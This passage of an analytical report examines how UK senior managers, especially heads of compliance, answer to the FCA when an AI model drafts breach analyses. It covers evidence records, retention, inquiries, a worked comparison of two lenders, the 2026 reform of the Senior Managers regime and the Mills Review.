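|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | Reviewers approve drafts in three minutes, and nobody checks the reviewers | Logs of the source records they opened, and results from planted errors |
| Unclear accountability | Compliance and technology each think the other chose the model's records | Statements of Responsibilities that name who chooses and who connects them |
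| Monitoring gaps | Nobody has reopened a closed incident since launch | Monthly samples, with the errors found and the action taken |
| Overreliance on a provider | The SMF16 holder has only the vendor's test results | The firm's own test on its own incidents |

Firms had reason to expect this. Earlier in 2026, the FCA said it was asking them how they govern AI, test models, monitor outcomes and explain decisions. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised that firms should be able to show how their AI governance works in practice. In *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), published by LawFuel, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and tells firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples.

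The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and is for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, reports that firms must communicate transparently, and Professional Adviser quotes a warning that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". These concerns are mostly about products that customers use, but the FCA's reminder that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers applies equally to an agent that closes incidents inside the compliance department.

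### What legal force the examples have

Neither publication creates a new rule. Addleshaw Goddard had already summarised the FCA's position as applying existing rules to AI rather than writing new ones, and LawFuel describes the October examples as help with applying that existing framework. A firm therefore does not break a rule merely by departing from an example of good practice, and it may have found a better method.

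In a case against an individual, an investigator could still cite the examples as evidence of what a competent SMF16 holder should have known, but only from 19 October 2026. The examples can also help a holder who followed them at the time. Because the FCA edits its web pages, the firm should save a dated copy of the version it relied on.

On 2 September, the FCA published observations on how advanced AI may affect firms' cyber resilience. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), these introduced no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations, so an SMF16 holder would have a weaker case relying on them than on the October examples.

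### The evidence file

An evidence file is the set of records that would let an outsider reconstruct how the firm chose, used and supervised the model. TLT advises firms to build in accountability and auditability from the start. Some records can only be made at the time, because nobody can later recreate how long a reviewer spent reading or prove that the firm set the pass mark before the test.

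| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to deploy, with the alternatives considered and the permitted types of incident | The holder weighed the risks before launch | Whether staff kept to the permitted types |
| Test results, with a threshold dated before the test | The holder had grounds to trust the model at launch | How a later version performs |
| Model version, settings, instructions and inputs | Which facts and rules the model had | Why it generated that answer |
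| First draft and final version | What the reviewer changed | Whether an unchanged draft was right |
| Times at which the reviewer opened the draft and the source records | Whether there was time for a proper check | Whether the reviewer was paying attention |
| Challenges and escalations | Staff could question a draft, and somebody answered | Whether an empty log means good drafts or silent staff |
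| Management reports | What the holder could have known, and when | Whether the holder read them |
| The holder's response to bad results | The holder acted on a known weakness | Whether the action was enough |

The last record is probably the most valuable, and firms seem to be poor at keeping it. Financial Institutions News reports that a separate FCA review covering customer communications found weak evidence of testing, unclear use of management information and no follow-up on whether changes worked. An SMF16 holder who orders a correction should therefore also record when it will be checked and what the check finds.

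The model's inputs are the easiest record to lose. Suppose the lender stores only a link to the loan records that the model searched. Once the lender corrects the 3,000 wrong balances, the link leads to the corrected figures, and nobody can tell what the model received. The lender needs to keep a copy of the relevant fields as they stood on the day of the assessment, along with the exact instructions and the edition of the FCA's rules that the model was given.

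The firm cannot count on running the case again, because the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model and a second run may give a different answer. The model's own explanation is no substitute for the saved inputs. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that poor explainability does not excuse non-compliance, including where a third party supplied the model.

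Vendors often hold the version history. According to Wraight, the regulators' latest survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm. A vendor may delete inputs and outputs after a few weeks unless the contract requires longer retention, and may have no duty to keep anything after the contract ends. The lender should export the logs to its own storage, where compliance staff can read but not edit them.

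### Retention, handover and privilege

SYSC 9, the record-keeping chapter of the FCA Handbook, requires firms to keep orderly records that are sufficient for the FCA to monitor their compliance. It sets a five-year minimum for records of much investment business. Under its guidance, firms should keep most other records for as long as they remain relevant to the purpose they were made for. No FCA rule sets a retention period specifically for AI breach analyses.

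A five-year retention period could easily be too short for a missed breach. If the lender misses a breach in 2027 and the FCA learns of it from a complaint in 2032, the six-year limit on proceedings against an individual could run until 2038. A cautious firm might keep each incident's file for at least ten years, and the model's launch and test records for at least ten years after the model is retired. But UK data protection law bars a firm from keeping personal data longer than it needs to. The firm can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by replacing customers' names with reference numbers and keeping only the relevant fields.

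A firm has to stop automatic deletion as soon as an investigation looks likely. Under section 177 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, a person who suspects an investigation is coming and destroys relevant documents commits a crime, unless they can show they did not intend to conceal facts. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The firm should therefore be able to suspend deletion in the vendor's systems as well as its own.

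When an SMF16 holder leaves, FCA rules require banks, insurers and enhanced firms to take all reasonable steps to give the successor the information they would reasonably expect to need. Under the FCA's guidance, this should include judgement and opinion as well as facts. A useful handover note for the lender would record that the model missed 6% of notifiable incidents in its last test, that the drafts are weakest where operations has supplied the count, and that the technology team has promised to connect the letter records by March. The note would also be evidence that the successor had been told about these weaknesses and the March deadline.

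The emails and minutes that would support a departing senior manager's defence belong to the firm. The manager should not take copies of customer records home, but can ask for a contractual right to see relevant documents if a regulator later investigates their conduct. This right is much easier to negotiate before a dispute.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made mainly to give or obtain legal advice. It also protects some documents created mainly for litigation that is reasonably expected. Section 413 of the Act stops a regulator from using its statutory powers to obtain this material. A routine breach analysis usually falls outside both categories, because the firm would have produced it anyway. Copying in a lawyer does not change this. Privilege over a lawyer's advice also does not cover the underlying facts, such as the number of wrong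 balances.

Legal privilege normally belongs to the firm, so an SMF16 holder who closed an incident because an in-house lawyer advised that it was not notifiable may be unable to use that advice in their own defence without the firm's consent. The holder can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a separate, factual note of what they knew, decided and did.

### How an inquiry would run

An inquiry usually starts with a supervisor asking the firm when it discovered the error, how many customers it affected and why the FCA heard so late. The firm has to answer openly under Principle 11, and section 165 lets the regulator require documents. Many missed breaches would probably end at this stage, with a correction and some redress.

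The firm's first answer to a supervisor deserves as much care as the original notification. Saying that "a qualified person reviews every assessment" may describe the policy accurately but mislead the supervisor about how the work is done. The supervisor can then ask for records of how long reviewers spent reading each assessment.

Such questions may come sooner in future. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA plans to automate more of its supervision and intervene faster. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, spoke on the subject in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), the day the October examples appeared. Software that compared complaints with notifications could plausibly identify a lender with hundreds of complaints about balances but no matching notification.

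If the answers leave doubts, the regulator can use section 166 to commission a report from a skilled person, typically an accountancy, law or consultancy firm, and the regulated firm normally pays. At the lender, the skilled person might reopen several hundred closures, interview the reviewers and repeat the launch test. The vendor would have to help, because section 166 requires people who have provided relevant services to the firm to give reasonable assistance. This duty may be hard to enforce against a company abroad.

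A skilled person examines the firm's controls and does not decide whether an individual committed misconduct. But the report goes to the regulator, and a finding that "management did not monitor the model" soon prompts the regulator to ask which manager was responsible. The SMF16 holder should correct factual errors in the draft report if given the chance.

The regulator can investigate a senior manager without first getting a skilled person's report. Under section 168, it can appoint investigators where circumstances suggest misconduct, and it normally notifies the manager in writing. Once notified, the manager usually needs a separate lawyer from the firm's, because the firm may find it convenient to blame one manager. Investigators can require documents and compel the manager to attend an interview, and a court can punish an unjustified refusal as contempt. The regulator generally can't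 use compelled answers against the manager in a criminal trial, but it can use them in a misconduct case.

The investigators then usually set out their findings in a preliminary report and invite a response. The FCA may drop the case, offer to settle with a 30% discount on the fine for agreeing early, or issue the warning notice that starts the formal decision process. Most of the evidence at every stage will come from what people did or didn't write down before they expected an investigation.

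### Two heads of compliance and one missed breach

Suppose two lenders start using the same model in January. Shah is the SMF16 holder at one and Collins at the other. In April, at each lender, the model labels the late-statement incident "not notifiable" based on 310 wrong balances, and a reviewer approves the draft in three minutes. Complaints already in the files point to the second letter template, so both lenders have broken the notification rules. The following May, a customer's complaint reveals that 3,000 balances were wrong.

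Shah set a threshold before launch and has samples from every month. In June, a sample included two drafts that relied on counts nobody had checked. Within a week, she barred reviewers from closing any incident without an independent count and reopened 60 incidents that had already been closed. Collins had a policy that a human reviews every assessment.

| Likely question | Shah | Collins |
|---|---|---|
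| Why did you trust the model? | A dated threshold of five misses in 100, and a test with four | A letter from the vendor |
| What did a review involve? | A checklist, which until June did not require an independent count | The policy does not define "review" |
| How did you know that reviews worked? | Someone else reopened 25 closures a month | Every draft had an approval |
| What warnings did you have? | The June sample | Monthly reports of 99% approval and seventy-second reading times |
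| What did you do about them? | Changed the process within a week and checked the change in August | No recorded action |
| Why did the April incident stay closed? | She reopened closures logged as "customer letters", and operations had logged this one as a "software change" | Nobody reopened any closures |

Shah's firm could answer a supervisor within days, and the answer might well satisfy them about her own conduct. If the case went further, investigators would concentrate on the narrow search in June. They could say that she should have searched for unchecked counts, because that was the fault and it can occur under any label. She could reply that 60 closures was a proportionate start given what she knew. Investigators could also question her conduct in January, because a head of compliance might have been expected to foresee that incident logs would be wrong. The FCA would probably struggle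 to prove misconduct, but the narrow search is a real weakness and another decision-maker might take a stricter view.

Collins has a much harder interview. He received the approval rate and reading times every month, so he can't say he had no warning, and he can't use the policy to show what his reviewers did. A finding against him is still not certain. His lawyer could argue that monthly samples would not have helped him either, because a random sample of 25 from roughly 158 closures a month has only about a one-in-six chance of including any particular incident. The FCA's better argument is that a defined review would have made a difference, since opening five accounts outside the list would almost certainly have exposed an error rate this high. It could also rely on SC1 or SC2 and the general lack of control.

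Collins might have supervised well without writing it down. If two reviewers testify that he sat with them every Thursday, criticised drafts in detail and sent several back, the FCA would have to answer that evidence. A tribunal may prefer documents written at the time, but a missing document doesn't prove that a conversation never happened. System logs showing that drafts went back on Thursdays would help him considerably.

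A skilled person might also find that the two lenders missed breaches at a similar rate in their first three months. This would embarrass Shah but would not show that she acted unreasonably, because the legal test covers the steps she took and not only her results. Her position would be far worse if she had seen the June sample and waited until October, because her own file would prove that she knew of the weakness. Collins, who has only his approval statistics, might be harder to prosecute on that point.

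### Whether this rewards paperwork

Shah appears to do better partly because she wrote things down, and many managers would object that this rewards documenting control more than exercising it. They have a point, because Hickman and Brener's interviewees were more confident that documentation had improved than that culture had. Language models have also made paperwork almost effortless, since a model can generate a thoughtful-looking challenge to its own draft, a reply and a set of committee minutes in less time than the reviewer spends on the original.

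Written reasoning has therefore lost some of its value as evidence. Policies, attestations, training certificates and approval counts are the weakest records, because a firm can produce all of them without anyone opening a loan account. It is much harder to produce the following without real oversight:

- sample results in which somebody outside the review team found errors, with the account records attached
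- system logs showing that reviewers opened records the draft did not cite
- catch rates for planted errors that the reviewers did not know about
- a notification to the FCA that followed a reviewer's rejection of a "not notifiable" draft
- a suspension of the model that caused a backlog, with the complaints from the business

These records tend to involve a second system or another person, and often a cost the firm would have preferred to avoid. A determined team could still game some of them, for instance by opening five accounts and closing them unread. Investigators would then have to compare the logs with the number of errors the reviewers found.

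The objection is strongest for small firms. The director of the twelve-person lender may know every loan personally and keep few notes. A short entry for each incident, listing which accounts the director opened and what they contained, would take two minutes and be more useful than a long AI policy. At larger firms, quarterly reviews may come too late for a process that runs all day. An article on Mondaq suggests that control functions that carry out periodic reviews may need to be redesigned to respond faster.

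A recorded bad test result proves what the SMF16 holder knew, so some managers may conclude that it is safer not to test. The FCA can treat the lack of testing as a failure in itself, but it will find it harder to show what an untested model would have got wrong. A regulator that wants candid records has to give credit to managers who find a problem and deal with it promptly. No published AI case yet shows how much credit they would get.

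## What the review of the regime has changed and may examine next

Regulators could tell managers, without waiting for a case, how much credit they would get for finding and fixing a fault. In 2026 they were already rewriting parts of the regime and, separately, publishing material on AI. The government, the FCA and the PRA are reviewing the regime to make it cheaper for firms, while MPs and the Mills Review have pressed the FCA to explain how senior managers should oversee AI. The two pieces of work are easy to confuse because the FCA published its AI examples on 19 October 2026 and its latest proposals for trimming the regime three days later.

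### The review to cut the regime's cost

The previous government asked for evidence on the regime in 2023. In July 2025, its successor consulted on changing the statute, while the FCA and the PRA consulted on changing their own rules. The government received 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and trade bodies. The government and both regulators published their decisions on 22 April 2026. All three aim to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability.

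Phase 1 consists of rule changes that needed no new legislation, most of which took effect on 24 April. According to an article on Mondaq, criminal record checks now stay valid for six months instead of three. A firm that needs temporary cover for a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval rather than to obtain it, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists further changes from 10 July. For example, an SMF18 holder at an FCA-only firm can now, where appropriate, take on any Prescribed Responsibility, such as that of an absent colleague.

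The rule on temporary cover could affect who is accountable for a breach-analysis model. If the lender's SMF16 holder leaves suddenly, a deputy could run compliance for 12 weeks and then until the regulator decides on an application for approval, which the regulators aim to do within two months. The duty of responsibility appears to cover only approved senior managers, so the person supervising the model might be outside it for almost five months. The lender should record who answers for the model during that time.

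Other changes need an Act of Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Bill started in the House of Lords in May 2026 and reached the Commons on 15 September. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), a page last updated on 27 November, it appears to be at committee stage there, when MPs go through a bill clause by clause and can amend it. The government said in April that it would legislate to:

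- remove certification, including the annual reassessment, from the statute
- let firms notify a regulator of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first
- repeal the detailed requirements for Statements of Responsibilities
- repeal the duties to report disciplinary action over conduct-rule breaches and to train staff in the conduct rules

In each case, the regulators could put lighter requirements in their rulebooks. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, adds that a firm would have to use the notification route for any senior role that qualified for it. The law firm HFW notes that regulators could still insist on approving appointments at a particular firm.

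The regulators opened the Phase 2 consultations before the Bill had passed. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects its proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. This implies a current cost of roughly £434 million a year. Firms would still have to check that the relevant staff are competent and suitable. The consultations close on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final requirements in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the Bill in time.

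*FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance underwriters at Lloyd's, called for faster implementation of the changes. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers are more worried about the notification route, which they warn could let unsuitable people through.

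### What lighter rules would mean for AI-assisted compliance

Neither the government's April response nor EconoTimes' account of Phase 2 mentions AI, and AI is not among the ten subjects on the FCA's list of Phase 1 measures. The parts of the Bill that law firms have described concern appointments and paperwork rather than technology. The reforms would still change what a regulator, or an SMF16 holder, can find out about the people who work with a model.

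Ending certification would probably matter little for the junior reviewer, who often has no certificate. It would matter more for someone like the head of the breach team, whom the firm may have to certify. The annual assessment is an obvious occasion to ask whether that person can recognise a bad draft, though little may be lost where the certificate has become a formality. An SMF16 holder who delegates to the head of the breach team must still have good reason to think that person competent, and without an annual assessment would need other evidence, such as how many planted errors the team catches.

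Lighter Statements of Responsibilities could make it harder to establish who was responsible on a particular date. Respondents complained about having to update statements for temporary delegations, changes in reporting lines and interim cover, and several wanted to report only material or permanent changes. Suppose the lender's technology team takes over choosing the records for four months while the firm replaces its loan system, and the model misses the second letter template in the third month. If temporary changes did not require an update, the statements would still name compliance. A dated internal note would solve this, and respondents suggested keeping internal records of minor changes.

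The FCA would also receive fewer reports about individual misconduct. For most staff below senior manager, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to report the outcome. The lender would no longer have to report, as it does at present, an ordinary written warning given to an analyst who approved a draft despite complaints that contradicted it. If thirty lenders each gave one analyst such a warning, the FCA might not learn from these reports that careless approval of AI drafts had become common.

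Notification would remove the FCA's chance to question some candidates before they start. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) predicts a significant fall in the number of roles facing enhanced checks. If SMF16, the head of compliance, becomes a notified role at larger firms, the FCA could no longer routinely ask candidates before appointment how they would supervise a model that drafts breach analyses. The person appointed would still be subject to the duty of responsibility and the senior manager conduct rules.

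According to EconoTimes, the FCA acknowledges that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer preventive tools, and it points to firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards. These safeguards are slightly awkward to rely on for AI-assisted work, because Mills expects that managers will find it harder to show they took reasonable steps as systems become more autonomous. If the regime relies less on advance checks, managers need to know what regulators will expect of them afterwards.

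### What MPs asked for and how the FCA replied

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI that it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability for harm caused by AI, including how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems in their areas. Days later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts also wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers answering for AI failures.

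According to BCLP, Jessica Rusu had already told the committee's inquiry that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules". David Geale, the executive director who told the committee that individuals were "on the hook", treated explainability and governance as non-negotiable, particularly where a model's decisions affect consumers.

After the report, the FCA agreed to publish guidance but not to write new rules. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators accepted that firms need more clarity on how existing rules apply to AI, and the FCA committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice. *AI in asset management*, a guide by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, reports that the FCA invited the industry's views on good AI practice in May 2026 and repeated in June that it planned no AI-specific rules.

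### The Mills Review's recommendation on accountability

The Mills Review came out in July 2026, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents it as following MPs' criticism of the regulators. The Review's third priority recommendation is that the FCA consider monitoring the transition to more autonomous AI and adapting its frameworks. Mills expects people in firms to move towards the approver and observer roles, with decisions spread across several connected systems, some belonging to suppliers. This makes it harder to show how an outcome arose or where an error started. The firm and its managers remain accountable even for parts of a model they do not control, and Mills notes that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it.

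The recommendation contains five actions. The right-hand column applies them to breach analysis and is not from the Review.

| Action for the FCA | Possible application to breach analysis |
|---|---|
| Track how firms move along the autonomy spectrum, and where accountability becomes a greater concern | Ask firms how often reviewers change a draft, not only whether a person approves it |
| Clarify how existing frameworks apply, including how senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps | Say whether a three-minute review without the loan records can count |
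| Strengthen expectations on evidence of outcomes and control, with testing that continues after launch | Expect monthly samples of closed incidents and a response to bad results |
| Use supervisory evidence to assess whether to interpret frameworks more explicitly or adapt them | Reconsider the rules if several firms miss breaches in the same way |
| Make supervision, policy and rulemaking respond faster to changes in AI | Update guidance when a new kind of model makes an example obsolete |

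Mills also wants the FCA, with the PRA, to support better management of model risk where it affects conduct, and where it affects the financial soundness of firms that the PRA does not supervise. That could matter a good deal to the lender if only the FCA regulates it, because the PRA's model-risk statement would not apply to it. Mills thinks that validating a model at a single point in time often works poorly for models that drift, invent facts or behave unexpectedly, and that smaller firms will have to develop their governance too.

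Mills words these recommendations cautiously, saying that the FCA should "consider" most of them and can carry them out within the existing framework. The FCA should also set expectations in proportion to autonomy and risk, without constraining adoption. Mills separately recommends that the FCA's AI Lab build its own capability to assess models, but says this should not become a certification function. If the FCA follows that advice, an SMF16 holder will have no official certificate for the lender's model to point to.

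So far, the FCA has responded mainly by publishing guidance. The October examples and the November statement on AI agents both fit the action to clarify existing frameworks. The actions to track autonomy and decide whether to adapt the rules will take longer because they depend on what supervisors find.

### Whether the October guidance was enough

The FCA met the committee's deadline with more than two months to spare and covered the right subject, governance and accountability. It is more doubtful whether the FCA answered the question about senior managers.

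David Rundle complained in Investment Week that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations". His complaint seems largely fair on this point, although lawyers who advise senior managers have a professional interest in clear limits on liability. Most SMF16 holders already knew that weak oversight and poor monitoring are bad, and published summaries of the examples do not mention how much assurance is enough. An SMF16 holder whose reviewers spend three minutes on each draft would learn that the FCA might object, but not whether monthly sampling would make the arrangement acceptable.

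In the FCA's defence, no single level of assurance would suit both a twelve-person lender and a bank with thousands of incidents a year. Under the statute, each manager is judged in their own circumstances, and if the FCA published a figure, everyone would soon aim for it. But the FCA could describe example cases and say how it would view them, without setting a figure. The October guidance therefore seems to have met the committee's deadline but only part of its request on senior managers. The FCA updated the page on 1 December and could still add such cases.

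### Five ways to settle the question

The FCA could leave matters there or go further. The table sets out five options and the support for each.

| Option | What it would involve | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The existing rules and the October examples stay as they are | No firm asked Mills for a different accountability model, and the regulators oppose AI-specific rules |
| Worked examples | The FCA describes particular cases and says how it would judge them | The closest option to what the Treasury Committee and Mills requested, though neither specified this form |
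| A definition of reasonable steps for AI | A rule lists what a manager must do | Davidson's legal experts want gaps closed, but not necessarily this way; the FCA has ruled out prescriptive AI rules |
| A safe harbour | A manager who meets set conditions does not face action | No official body appears to have proposed one, though it would answer the complaints about unfair burdens that HCR Law reports |
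| A dedicated responsibility | One senior manager answers for the firm's AI | A minority of respondents in 2023; the regulators and most respondents were against it |

If the law stayed as it is, careless managers would still be accountable. Collins, the head of compliance who saw 99% approval rates every month and did nothing, would have to explain himself under the existing test. But managers who want to do better would have to guess what is enough, perhaps until the first AI case in the early 2030s. Some would spend too much on checks that catch little, and others would copy their competitors.

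Worked examples would help most if they changed one fact at a time. The FCA could start with a firm where reviewers have three minutes per draft and no access to the loan records, and nobody reopens closed incidents. The second version could add a monthly sample of 25 closures. In the third, the sample could find two errors and the manager could wait four months to act. For each version, the FCA would say whether it expects more from the SMF16 holder. The examples would date quickly and some firms would copy them without thinking, but they would give some protection to managers who followed them.

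A definition would be firmer but harder to get right. Parliament wrote the reasonable-steps test into the statute, so a definition that bound a tribunal under section 66A would need another Act. Collins would fail a definition that required a manager to test the model before launch, say what a review involves, sample closed incidents and act on bad results. But a manager who reopened only ten of 1,900 closures a year could pass. If six of those closures were missed breaches, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of including at least one. A minimum sample size would fix that, but the twelve-person lender might not have that many incidents.

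The value of a safe harbour depends on its conditions. If it protected every manager whose staff reviewed each draft, it would protect Collins even if the reviews caught almost nothing. The firm would still be liable for the missed breaches, but Collins, who is best placed to improve the process, would have less reason to do so.

A much narrower safe harbour could remove the incentive not to test a model. The FCA could promise not to use a test result as evidence of misconduct against a manager who reported it to the board and began correcting the fault within, say, 30 days. The firm would still have to notify the FCA at once of any missed breach the test revealed. The FCA's recognition of industry codes for some markets it does not regulate is a loose precedent. Following a recognised code tends to show that a person has met proper standards of market conduct. An industry code on testing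 AI could work similarly, though the firms writing it might set the standard too low.

Regulators could presumably add a senior management function for AI without new legislation. The government had planned to legislate so that they could reduce the number of functions, but then concluded that they already had the power to change it. Adding a function would fit poorly with a programme to halve the regime's burden, and it would do little about brief reviews. An AI executive might notice the seventy-second reading times and ask for planted errors, but the SMF16 holder would still have to make the decisions on breaches.

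Worked examples look like the best next step because the FCA could publish them without legislation and withdraw any that proved wrong. They would be even better if the FCA also stated clearly how it treats managers who test their models and act promptly on bad results.

### Questions a review may examine

The Phase 2 consultations do not appear to ask about AI, but firms can raise it in their responses. The government's April response says the regulators may consider reforms that do not depend on the Bill, which could include a change on AI. In the table, "stated" means Parliament's committee, the government, a regulator or the Mills Review has raised the question. "Inferred" means the question follows from the rules and from the lender's example.

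| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| How much assurance should a senior manager have about an AI system? | Stated by the Treasury Committee |
| How can a manager demonstrate reasonable steps when a system adapts or several systems share a decision? | Stated by the Mills Review |
| How should firms test a model after launch and deal with changes in its behaviour? | Stated by the Mills Review |
| At what level of autonomy would the rules themselves need to change? | Stated by the Mills Review |
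| Which senior roles can move from approval to notification? | Stated by the FCA and the PRA in Phase 2 |
| Should SMF16 stay subject to approval where a model does much of the compliance team's work? | Inferred |
| What must a Statement of Responsibilities contain once the statute no longer says? | Stated by the government, which leaves the answer to the regulators |
| Should the statement name who chooses a model's records and instructions? | Inferred |
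| Does a brief approval count as human review if the reviewer cannot see the underlying records? | Inferred |
| Does a firm "have" information that a model has flagged but nobody has read? | Inferred |
| Would fewer conduct reports hide a pattern of careless approvals? | Inferred from the FCA's warning that it may receive less information |
| How much credit should a manager get for finding a model's errors and correcting them? | Inferred |
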